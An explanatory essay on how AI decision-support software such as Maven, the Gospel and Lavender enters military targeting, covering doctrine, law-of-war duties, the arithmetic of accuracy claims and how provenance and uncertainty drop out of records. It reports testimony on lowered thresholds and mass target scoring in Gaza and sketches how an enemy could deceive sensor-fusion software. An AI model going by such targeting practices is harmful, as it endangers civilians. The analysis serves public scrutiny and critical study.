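# How AI changes the production, interpretation and execution of military decisions

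## How a military decision is made and where AI enters

An armed force usually decides to attack something in stages. Staff collect data, turn it into intelligence, identify possible targets, match weapons to them, seek approval, strike, and then assess the effects. This chain of people and machines is a decision pipeline, and armed forces now use artificial intelligence at many of its stages. They usually do so through an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), which is software that uses AI to gather and analyse data and to offer assessments, targets or plans to the people who decide. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives as examples Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the American Maven Smart System, for which every US combatant command had licences by early 2026.

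People still formally make military decisions, but AI software affects which facts reach them, which options they see and how fast an approved order travels. To understand how, one needs to know the procedure that armed forces have added the software to.

### Three descriptions of the same work

Military staffs describe this procedure with three overlapping models. The first, the intelligence cycle, describes how they find things out. British doctrine, in *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*, divides it into direction, collection, processing and dissemination. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) summarises the American version, which has six parts: staff plan and direct the work, collect data, process it into a usable form, analyse the results and write them up, pass the product to the people who need it, and judge how well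 it served them. All six run at the same time throughout the operation.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Intelligence* (2013) distinguishes information from intelligence, which analysts produce by relating information to other information and weighing it against past experience. A photograph of lorries outside a building is information, while the judgement that the lorries carry rockets is intelligence. That judgement can be wrong, because the enemy may be deceiving the analysts or the same facts may support another interpretation.

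The targeting cycle is the repeated procedure for setting aims, finding and checking targets, choosing weapons, striking and assessing the results. The fullest public account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the cycle into six phases, and NATO doctrine is largely the same. Planned targets go through "deliberate" targeting, which is compressed into "dynamic" targeting for targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours.

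The observe-orient-decide-act loop, or OODA loop, comes from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd and is abstract enough to fit a pilot in a dogfight as well as a headquarters. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show where decision-support software fits. The software sorts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation (observe and orient), then generates and ranks courses of action (decide). The loop also explains much of AI's appeal to commanders, because completing it faster than the enemy lets a force act on more current information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the hope that AI will both accelerate and improve the loop, which are separate claims that each need their own evidence.

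### One warehouse, from first image to damage assessment

Suppose a US-led force faces an enemy that fires rockets at a port. The joint force commander, who directs all the services in the operation, sets the aim of stopping the rockets. The commander's guidance also sets priorities and the criteria for identifying targets, and it specifies who may validate those targets.

A collection manager points a satellite at the roads behind the front, and an image shows lorries at a warehouse on the edge of a town. Imagery analysts compare the image with older ones, and signals analysts find radio traffic from a rocket unit nearby. Targeteers, the staff who specialise in developing targets, then study the warehouse as one part of the enemy's rocket supply. They assess how much depends on it, how soon its loss would affect the launch crews, and how quickly the enemy could replace it.

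If the warehouse looks worth pursuing, a targeteer nominates it for development and opens an electronic target folder for the imagery, intelligence and legal notes. Nobody has permission to attack it yet. When the folder meets the command's quality standards, the warehouse joins a list of candidates, and the commander may ask the intelligence agencies to vet it by giving their own view of what the building is. Vetting is optional, and the agencies' answer does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets that analysts could easily mischaracterise or that may serve civilians as well as soldiers, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies.

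Next, a validation board checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's orders on when it may fire). Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places, which they are supposed to update continuously. Once the board validates the warehouse, the air, land or maritime commander can make a target nomination, a proposal to add it to the list of targets to attack in a given period. The joint force commander approves, changes or rejects that list.

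Meanwhile, weaponeers calculate which weapon would achieve the intended effect and how many it would take. Closing a building for a week, for example, takes something different from destroying its contents. Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage. Their figures inform the commander, but doctrine rules out authorising a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the concerns about civilian harm exceed the limits set for that theatre, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the president. A military lawyer advises throughout.

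Planners then pair the warehouse with aircraft, crews, escorts and refuelling tankers, and write the air tasking order, which lists every mission for a 24-hour period. The standard timetable for the whole process is 72 hours. Staffs develop targets from 60 to 36 hours before the flying day begins, choose and allocate weapons and aircraft from 48 to 18 hours before, and write orders from 18 to 12 hours before. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the timetable to the Vietnam War, and one of them saw it repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks in Iraq in 2003. They add that staffs have coordinated the target list mostly through spreadsheets and slides, that different headquarters hold different versions of these, and that such mismatches can kill civilians or friendly troops. Much of the case for using AI here is that the manual process is slow and also produces errors.

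On the day of the strike, the squadron plans its mission and the staff check again that the warehouse still matters to the commander's aim, that the coordinates are right and that the identification is still correct. Days may have passed since the board met, and months since the first image. If someone had instead spotted the rockets on a lorry about to leave, the force would have used dynamic targeting, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same general standards apply, but the target file may contain less information.

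After the strike, analysts compare new images with the old ones. They judge the damage at three levels. Here, they might assess whether the roof is gone, whether the warehouse can still be used for storage, and whether the rocket supply has been disrupted. They also check how the weapons performed and what else the strike hit, then recommend for or against a second attack. Their findings go back into the databases for the next round.

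The commander in this story made a decision about one entry on a list, after others had settled what the building was, how much it mattered and what harm to expect. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out that force is used at the execution stage, but the decision to use it can begin at any earlier stage. An early error can therefore reach the commander looking like an established fact, with or without AI.

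### What an AI-DSS does

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concede that the literature has no single definition of an AI-DSS. They define it by six functions, which are applied here to the warehouse.

| Function | What the software does | With the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds, in or near real time, and links them in one knowledge base | Ties images, radio intercepts and weather reports to one location |
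| Generate | Produces information and suggestions suited to each user's role | Flags the unusual lorry traffic and suggests the building as a target |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | The lawyer sets up a map of protected sites nearby |
| Automate | Performs many of the steps that put a decision into effect | Formats and sends the strike order after approval |
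| Share | Gives other authorised users the same knowledge base, filtered where necessary | An allied headquarters sees the target without the intercepts |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Passes coordinates to a weapon-control system without retyping |

A system must perform all six functions to meet this definition, which suits a large platform such as Maven. Blanchard and Bruun set a lower bar, requiring a decision-support system only to describe a situation, predict what comes next or recommend an action. By their standard, a program that only picks out vehicles in drone footage counts if it uses modern AI methods. The lower bar is more useful for tracing risk, because a narrow tool can put an error into the pipeline as easily as a broad one. The term "decision support" obscures the fact that two functions on the CSET list, automate and interface,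 operate mostly after the decision.

### Neighbouring systems, and the trouble with the word "AI"

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and apply force to targets without further human intervention. It works only in the execution phase, whereas an AI-DSS can be useful throughout the cycle. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, but the same mistake by an AI-DSS leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

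That extra human step helps explain why diplomats have spent years on autonomous weapons and far less time on decision support. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to the assumption behind this, that software is benign if it only assists people. They cite reports of Israel's use of such systems since October 2023 and argue that the software now identifies, selects and nominates targets. The protection the human step gives depends on whether the person can find the software's errors and has the time and standing to act on them.

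Changing a setting can also move a system across the boundary. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend on configuration and orders as much as on the machine.

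Wood and colleagues date computerised decision aids to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. By the 1980s, Patriot and the naval Aegis system contained expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by specialists. An engineer can read these rules to see why the program gave its answer. Most current systems instead learn patterns from large amounts of data, which lets them handle images, speech and text that no one could reduce to rules. However, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and they tend to fail in conditions unlike those they were built for.

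Some worries apply to both old and new software. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2018 against relying on automation in place of targeting expertise. In their example, weather data passes from machine to machine, and the person who uses it may not know whether a forecaster has reviewed it and may make a risky decision based on expired information.

A general chatbot answers typed questions, largely from patterns in its training text, and by itself has no live feed of sensor reports and no connection to a weapon-control system. A language model can still be one component of an AI-DSS. The American software company Palantir advertises this in its MetaConstellation platform, where image-recognition models track vehicles, other models process text, and users ask questions in plain English.

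"AI" is therefore a poor name for these systems. Wood and colleagues sort military uses into decision support, weapons, operational support such as logistics, and office work, and show that an objection to one often does not apply to another. The fear that an operator will approve a target too readily is irrelevant to a drone that has lost contact with its operator. Questions about where a developer got its photographs arise for facial recognition but not for a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. Wood and colleagues would name the type of system instead of saying "AI" wherever possible. This is sound advice, but the Patriot case suggests that one also has to say what task the system performs and under what orders, context that Wood and colleagues deliberately set aside.

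### Three legal duties

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies whatever software a force uses. Three of its duties bear directly on targeting.

Distinction means attacking only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose that protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object such as the warehouse is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage. Both conditions must hold in the circumstances at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school, shop or museum that becomes a military objective when enemy troops occupy it and may cease to be one when they leave. The age of the information therefore matters legally as well as practically. If the rockets have gone and a food charity has moved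 in, the warehouse is no longer a military objective, even if last year's file on it was accurate.

States have disagreed about how to treat a possible target when its status is in doubt. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) presumes that an object normally devoted to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that the presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. In 2023 the US Defense Department revised its *Law of War Manual* to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

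Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but attacking it is likely to harm civilians. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful. No formula converts the military value of a rocket store into a number of lives, and software that estimates casualties does not assess the military advantage they must be weighed against.

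Precautions in attack are the practical steps that a force must take to spare civilians. It must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be lawful. Verification means checking with current information, before the attack, that the target matches its description in the file. This is the duty that most clearly depends on time, so a faster pipeline can help or hinder it. Staff can use the minutes saved on paperwork to check the target again or to move on to another one.

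### Where AI acts

AI enters this pipeline in three places. It helps produce intelligence by finding the lorries in thousands of images and flagging the warehouse as a possible target. It helps people interpret intelligence by summarising reports, estimating what the enemy will do and setting out courses of action, the alternative plans a staff presents to a commander. It also helps carry out decisions by turning an approval into orders, routing them to the units that will fire and sorting the first reports of damage. In practice, production and interpretation overlap, because a program that marks a building as a rocket store has already interpreted the image.

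## Turning data into intelligence and lists of targets

Armed forces brought AI into intelligence work because they were collecting far more data than their analysts could review. American drones filmed around the clock over Iraq and Afghanistan, and some of the footage went unwatched. Commercial satellites produce a similar excess. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's images, according to the CSIS explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

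### Maven, from labelled video to a shared map

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply image-recognition software to that footage, with Marine colonel Drew Cukor as its founding director. By December, people had labelled about 150,000 images by hand to teach the software what to look for. The Pentagon usually develops technology in sequence, with each office finishing its part before the next starts, and the software is often obsolete when it arrives. Maven's team instead labelled data, built networks and gathered users' feedback in repeated rounds, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner.

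"Maven" now refers both to the Pentagon programme, which includes object-recognition models, and to the Maven Smart System, a platform that runs on Palantir's software and takes in those models' output along with other data. By 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through the platform, including drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The platform puts this data on one map, whereas analysts used to consult it on separate systems, sometimes by collecting printouts from terminals in different places.

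Maven's use has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A senior Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Staff also use it for work beyond targeting, including supply, readiness and budget data (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). When that many people work from the same records, a mistake in one record can mislead all of them, though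 a correction can also reach them all.

### From pixels to a nomination

Raw data becomes a target nomination in several steps, which the warehouse from the previous section can again illustrate.

Turning data into lists of targets begins with object detection. Developers train a neural network on images in which people have drawn labelled boxes around lorries, tanks and ships. The network then draws boxes on new images and gives each box a class, such as "lorry", and a score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone sets a cut-off, and the software discards boxes that score below it. A lower cut-off lets through more real lorries, but also more sheds that the network has labelled as lorries. In Maven, the remaining boxes appear in yellow on the user's screen, and analysts review and validate the labels. The score measures how well a patch of pixels fits the class "lorry". It does not measure how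 likely it is that the lorry belongs to an army or that the building beside it is a lawful target.

The software then has to identify which records concern the same thing. The image has coordinates, an intercepted call has a phone number and a rough position, and an old property register has an address. Linking programs typically compare the details that records share, such as place, time or name, and join records that match closely enough. The program may fail to link the rocket unit's radio traffic to the warehouse, or may wrongly link it to the bakery next door.

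A data model gives joined records a common form. Maven's model, called an ontology, defines the kinds of object the system recognises (buildings, vehicles, people, units), their possible properties and how they can relate to each other. The warehouse becomes a single "building" object, with a field for its function and links to images, intercepts and a military unit. A lawyer and a weaponeer who click on it see the same entry. But an analyst's paragraph on why the building might hold rockets, or might hold fertiliser, has to be reduced to a value in the "function" field.

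With the objects and links in place, a program can score each building by how closely it resembles known rocket stores. The score might depend on lorry visits at night, distance to past launch sites and calls to known units. Staff work down the list in order of score until they run out of time or reach a cut-off. A targeteer then opens a folder on the warehouse and starts the vetting and validation described earlier.

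The ranking largely determines which buildings staff consider. The warehouse gets a folder because it ranked near the top, but staff may never examine a real rocket store that scored badly.

### What officers told reporters about the Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed public account of scoring in war is about Israel. According to RUSI, a London defence think tank, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts, who draw on drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on people's movements. Reporters have described two of the IDF's tools at length.

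The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on media reports, lists these as military sites, underground sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures attacked to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. In testimony republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a person who had worked in the target division said that staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist and felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

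The main source on Lavender, a system that scores people, is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024). This investigation, published with its sister outlet Local Call, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used such tools in the war. They said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those traits in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, does not mention Lavender but describes a general "target machine" that could use traits such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

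In a February 2023 presentation, the unit's head of AI described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning. Its developers supply one set of people whom the army already regards as militants and a much larger set whom nobody has classified, but no set of confirmed civilians. The larger set contains undiscovered militants as well as civilians, so the developers cannot directly count how many civilians the tool flags. They have to assume how many militants are in the larger set or investigate flagged people one by one.

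A review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reportedly found a similar gap in the Gospel after the 2021 fighting in Gaza. The system had data on what was a target but not on what was not, because the army had discarded the material analysts had examined and rejected.

The labels in Lavender's training data also caused problems. One of +972's sources, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A program that learns from these workers' phone records will tend to flag other people with similar communication patterns. The officers said Lavender wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people whose phone had once belonged to an operative.

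About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged it right about Hamas affiliation in 90% of cases, and the army then approved sweeping use of its lists. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people. The number depended on the cut-off score, and a senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold".

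B. described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was male, since the armed wings have no women. This check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but not one given to a son or brother, and B. said the latter cases made up most of Lavender's mistakes. Officers then entered names into tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when the person came home. One source recalled adding about 1,200 names to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

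### The army's reply

The IDF rejects this account. Its first long response, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says the army uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. A fuller explanation by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes Habsora as a tool that combines datasets and suggests which objects an analyst should study. Under the army's standing procedure, neither tool can be the sole basis for a target. An analyst must examine the suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says this makes the analysis better informed and less prone to error.

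Part of this reply is hard to reconcile with what one of the army's own officers has said publicly. In a talk at Tel Aviv University months before the war, a senior officer of Unit 8200 described a system that detects dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, and said "we rank the results and determine the threshold". That is a predictive model, whatever the army calls it and whether or not its name was Lavender. The officer also said that humans make the decisions. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, compares the two accounts and finds that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

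The dispute about practice is harder to settle, because a written procedure shows only what analysts were supposed to do. The officers describe what analysts did under a wartime approval that, they say, had relaxed the checks. Testimony from six people with first-hand experience is substantial evidence, but they are anonymous and did not see the whole operation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the systems, though the evidence suggests that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Access logs, if the army kept them, would be the most useful records, because they could show how long each analyst had a file open and whether they looked at the intercepts behind the score.

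### What "90% accurate" leaves open

Suppose the officers' figure is right. Its meaning depends on what the 90% is a percentage of, which the following invented example shows.

A population of 500,000 people includes 10,000 fighters. Two programs each find 90% of the fighters. They differ only in how often they wrongly flag one of the other 490,000 people.

| | Wrongly flags 2% of the rest | Wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest |
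|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Other people flagged | 9,800 | 980 |
| Total flagged | 18,800 | 9,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 90% |
| Fighters missed | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A developer could truthfully advertise either program as finding 90% of fighters. But more than half the people on the first program's list are not fighters, because it wrongly flags 2% of non-fighters, a much larger group. This is the base-rate problem, and it gets worse as the people sought become rarer. If the population contained only 1,000 fighters, the first program would find 900 of them and wrongly flag 9,980 other people, so only about 8% of the people it flagged would be fighters.

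Lavender's 90% seems to be the figure in the fourth row. The staff reportedly sampled people the program had already flagged, and such a sample measures the share of flags that are correct. The base-rate argument therefore gives no reason to think that half the list they sampled was wrong, though the 90% figure has other weaknesses.

The accuracy check applies only to the cut-off in use when the staff took the sample. Suppose the team in the example starts with the better program's list of 9,980 people, then lowers the cut-off until the program finds 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The list grows by 9,320 names, of which only 500, or about one in nineteen, are fighters. An officer who still relies on the original check would think each new name has a 90% chance of being right. Nobody outside the army knows how much Lavender's accuracy fell, but B.'s account of attacking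 at lower cut-offs describes this kind of change.

The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which ran much of Gaza's civil administration as well as an armed wing. If they used the same loose definition as the training data, they could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, by the legal researcher Emelie Andersin, argues that widening the category like this undermines the principle of distinction, because it makes targets of people who have done nothing to lose their protection.

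The war also changed how people in Gaza used phones. They were losing them, sharing them and handing them to relatives. If Lavender used frequent phone changes as a sign of militancy, as the Unit 8200 commander's book suggests such a machine might, this would have raised many civilians' scores.

Multiplying 37,000 by 10% gives 3,700 people wrongly marked, and Andersin similarly writes that thousands may have been misidentified. This is a reasonable rough estimate, but the list peaked at 37,000 when the definition was broad, so its error rate could have been higher than 10%. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the people wrongly marked were attacked.

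The 90% figure in the officers' account covers only the classification of a man as a fighter. An attack on him at home also depends on whether he still has the phone and whether the phone is in the building. If each of the three has a 90% chance of being true, and the errors are unrelated, all three are true only 73% of the time. According to Human Rights Watch, neither cell-tower positions nor a phone's GPS data is accurate enough on its own to guide a precision strike.

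### Three reports or one

Analysts guard against such errors by looking for corroboration, and the main service these platforms offer is linking sources. Extra sources provide stronger corroboration when they are independent of each other, as another invented example shows.

Before any reports arrive, an analyst gives the warehouse a 10% chance of being a rocket store, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three reports then say that it is one. Each has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning that such a report is four times as likely to appear if the building is a rocket store as if it is not. To update, the analyst multiplies the odds by 4 for each independent report:

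- One report gives odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.
- Two give 16 to 9, or 64%.
- Three give 64 to 9, or 88%.

Now suppose all three reports repeat one informer. A local agency wrote down the claim, a second agency summarised it, and an ally received the summary and filed it as its own. The second and third reports would exist whether or not the informer was right, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at 31%. In both cases, the screen may show three matching entries from three organisations. Many real cases fall in between. An imagery analyst who has read the informer's claim and then sees crates in a photograph has some new evidence, but having read the claim also makes the analyst more likely to decide that the crates hold rockets.

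Repetition is much older than AI, but automated linking makes it easier to miss because the software finds and stacks matching entries faster than anyone can trace them. The software's own output can also be mistaken for a new source. The IDF says that Habsora and Lavender work on intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised, and that they generate no new intelligence. If so, a suggestion from Habsora can direct an analyst to a building worth studying, but it is not additional evidence. An analyst who starts with one report and counts the software's flag, computed from that same report, as a second would raise their probability estimate from 31% to 64% without having learned anything. The army's rule that the analyst must examine the sources behind a suggestion is the right safeguard, but it works only if the analyst can see where those sources came from and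 has time to look.

### How age, origin and doubt drop out of a record

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, when someone collected it and how others altered it. The table follows an imaginary report on the warehouse to show how ordinary data handling can erase this record.

| Stage | What the record holds | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's report | Possible rocket store; image of 3 March; one untested informer | Nothing |
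| Agency database | Function: rocket store; image of 3 March; report number | "Possible"; "untested" |
| Ally's copy | Function: rocket store; updated 20 June | The image date; the report number |
| Merged object on the map | Function: rocket store; two sources | The fact that both entries share one origin |

Everyone in this example was careful by the standards of their own office. The agency's database has a fixed list of building types, which does not include "possible rocket store". The ally's system stamps each entry with the date it arrived, so the next reader cannot tell how old the image is. Agencies also often remove details of their sources before sharing a report, so that a leak will not expose the informer. When a targeteer opens the merged object, one uncertain claim from March looks like a fact that two organisations confirmed in June.

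Data that Human Rights Watch found in May 2024 may be a real example of old information mixed with new. The Israeli military had apparently published the data by accident in the source code of its evacuation website. The file divided Gaza into 620 blocks. Its population figures matched a census about ten years old, while its information on Israeli troops fitted the situation in mid-November 2023. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the file for, but the file resembled press descriptions of a system that monitored the evacuation of northern Gaza and helped officers decide what they could attack and with which weapons. A map built on such a file would show recent troop positions and decade-old population figures for the same block, without indicating that one was older than the other.

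That monitoring system reportedly tracked more than a million mobile phones, but a missing signal was ambiguous. A family might have gone south, or it might still have been at home with a flat battery because Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza. Human Rights Watch warns that commanders could wrongly conclude that few or no civilians remained in an area. This error would again come from the data model, which would store "no signal" as "nobody there" if it had no value for "unknown".

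A confidence score can also obscure uncertainty. A face-recognition program compares a blurred picture from a checkpoint with stored photographs and returns the best match with a score. Andersin points out that poor light, movement and awkward angles make false matches more likely, and that a misleadingly high confidence score can lead a commander to rely too much on a recommendation. If the program that links faces to names accepts every match above 0.8, for example, it records matches of 0.81 and 0.99 as the same kind of link, and later programs receive the link without the score.

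Software could prevent much of this loss. A data model can keep the original collection date with every copy, store "possible" as a value, and give each claim an identifier so that repeated copies count once. These features are easier to build into one shared platform than into a collection of spreadsheets and slides, which is a good reason to use systems like Maven. But a platform cannot restore a date that a source system never passed on, and filling the gap with the import date makes the problem worse.

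### Deception and corrupted data

Armies have always tried to mislead each other's analysts, and they can also try to mislead software that combines sensor reports. An enemy that knows the software looks for lorries and radio traffic can park old lorries beside an empty shed and leave a transmitter running. The enemy arranged what both the camera and the radio receiver would detect, so their reports aren't independent even though the sensors are separate. The calculation that gave 88% for three independent reports would then give a higher figure the more signs the enemy faked. Fighters can also hide by avoiding the traits a program looks for. If they stop changing phones, civilians will make up a larger share of the people who still do.

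Combining sensors also makes some deception harder, because a decoy has to fool several of them at once. A wooden launcher may fool a daylight camera while an infrared image shows no engine heat. That conflict warns analysts of a possible decoy, provided the software displays it instead of averaging the readings.

Data can be wrong without enemy interference. Someone transposes two digits in a coordinate, a translator mistakes a nickname for a surname, or a sensor's clock drifts so that a call appears to come from a house the caller had already left. A hostile insider or a hacker could make the same changes on purpose, and they would be hard to tell from accidents. Errors in training data spread further than errors in a single file, because the program applies what it has learned to everyone it assesses. If developers also retrain the program on flags that busy analysts approved, people it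 wrongly flagged become examples of militants in the new training data.

### What the software adds

Before these technologies, analysts rarely had time to check every source carefully. Cukor said in March 2026 that people used to spend about 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. That is a founder's estimate, but it fits what the CSET researchers found about spreadsheets and mismatched target lists. An analyst who no longer has to walk between terminals can compare more sources, which helps catch errors. For example, the intercept that placed the rocket unit at the warehouse might look much weaker beside a radar track showing the unit 30 kilometres away that evening. With separate systems, an analyst might never have seen the two reports together.

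Besides saving time, AI can draw on more sources at once than most analysts could hold in mind. The Israeli news site Ynetnews reported that the army's Gaza Brigade fed a new system hundreds of sources, including past launch sites, familiar firing techniques and updates from recent weeks of fighting. The brigade used it to calculate where Hamas rocket crews would appear along the border, and Israeli forces hit crews there at least twice. It is hard to judge the system from these hits without knowing how often it predicted a crew where none appeared.

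B., one of +972's sources, defended Lavender even though he called himself a mere stamp of approval. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Human analysts also make mistakes, and grief and anger can impair their judgement. Whether Lavender did worse than they would have done depends on the error rate of the manual process at a similar scale, which the army's statements do not include. The older process was also slower and, by the officers' account, allowed such attacks only against senior commanders, so it exposed fewer people to its errors. CSIS likewise gives no error rate for Maven's labels. It concludes that the platform can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its figures cover only speed and staffing.

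The most promising use of AI for protecting civilians may be detecting change. A program can compare each new image of a site with the last one, across thousands of sites, which no staff could do by eye. At the warehouse, it might flag that the lorries stopped coming in April and that people with handcarts now queue at the door each morning. An analyst could then find out that a food charity had moved in. The same models that detected the lorries can do this, but someone has to set them to keep watching buildings already on the target list, and the alert has to reach whoever holds the target's file.

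## Interpreting the evidence and drawing up options

Suppose the alert about the warehouse reaches the targeteer who holds its file. The file now contains an image of lorries from March, a claim about rockets from an untested informer, and a May image of people queuing with handcarts. At the interpretation step, the targeteer works out what this evidence means and what the force could do about it. The people might be collecting food, or the enemy might be using them to hide a store that is still full. The force could strike, keep watching, attack the lorries on the road or stop treating the warehouse as a target. Armed forces have started using language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft both the assessment and the list of options.

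### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, sets out which parts of a decision AI can take over. They define prediction as using available information to fill in missing information, and judgment as settling what one wants and how much each outcome is worth. It takes prediction to estimate the chance that the warehouse still holds rockets, and judgment to decide whether a day of less rocket fire on the port is worth the risk to the people in the queue.

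Machine learning makes prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, because predictions aren't useful without them, and so makes people more important in war. They expect automation to do well where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, and badly where the data are poor or the goal is hard to define.

They wrote before ChatGPT appeared, when most military AI returned a label or a score. A detector that returns "lorry, 0.8" leaves an officer to decide whether the lorry is worth striking. A language model can return a paragraph recommending a strike tonight. This is still prediction, because the model calculates which words are likely to come next. But its training text is full of people's judgments, so it also predicts the words people would use to express a judgment. A sentence such as "the strike is justified" mixes an estimate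 about the target with a view about acceptable harm, and the reader can't tell how much of each it contains.

People still supply those judgments, but some of these people work far from the headquarters, including the developers who chose the training text, the raters who marked the model's practice answers and whoever wrote its instructions. An officer can still use Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction to test each sentence of a machine-written assessment. If new evidence could show the sentence to be wrong, it is a prediction. If it depends on what someone is willing to risk, it is a judgment, and a person with the authority to take that risk should make it.

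### How a model turns reports into a summary

When an officer asks for a summary, the software usually first searches the database for passages that resemble the question. It copies them, along with the officer's instructions, into the prompt, which is the text the model works from. The model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word. Because the model generates each sentence rather than copying it from the reports, developers need further software to link the sentences to particular reports and check that they match.

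Language models are well suited to summarising. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) gave a handbook and a mission report to Microsoft's Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo. It summarised both well and kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats. However, when they repeated a conversation about possible military uses on another day, Copilot gave different suggestions for no apparent reason. Newer models are much more capable, but a staff would still want to know whether asking the same question twice produces the same assessment.

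The warehouse file shows how a summary can change the meaning of the evidence. An officer asks for the evidence on the enemy's rocket supply. The May report describes a queue and handcarts but doesn't mention rockets, so the search may leave it out of the prompt, where even an excellent model would need it to be. If the search does include the report, a model limited to 100 words still has to leave something out, and it can easily drop a detail that doesn't fit the main story.

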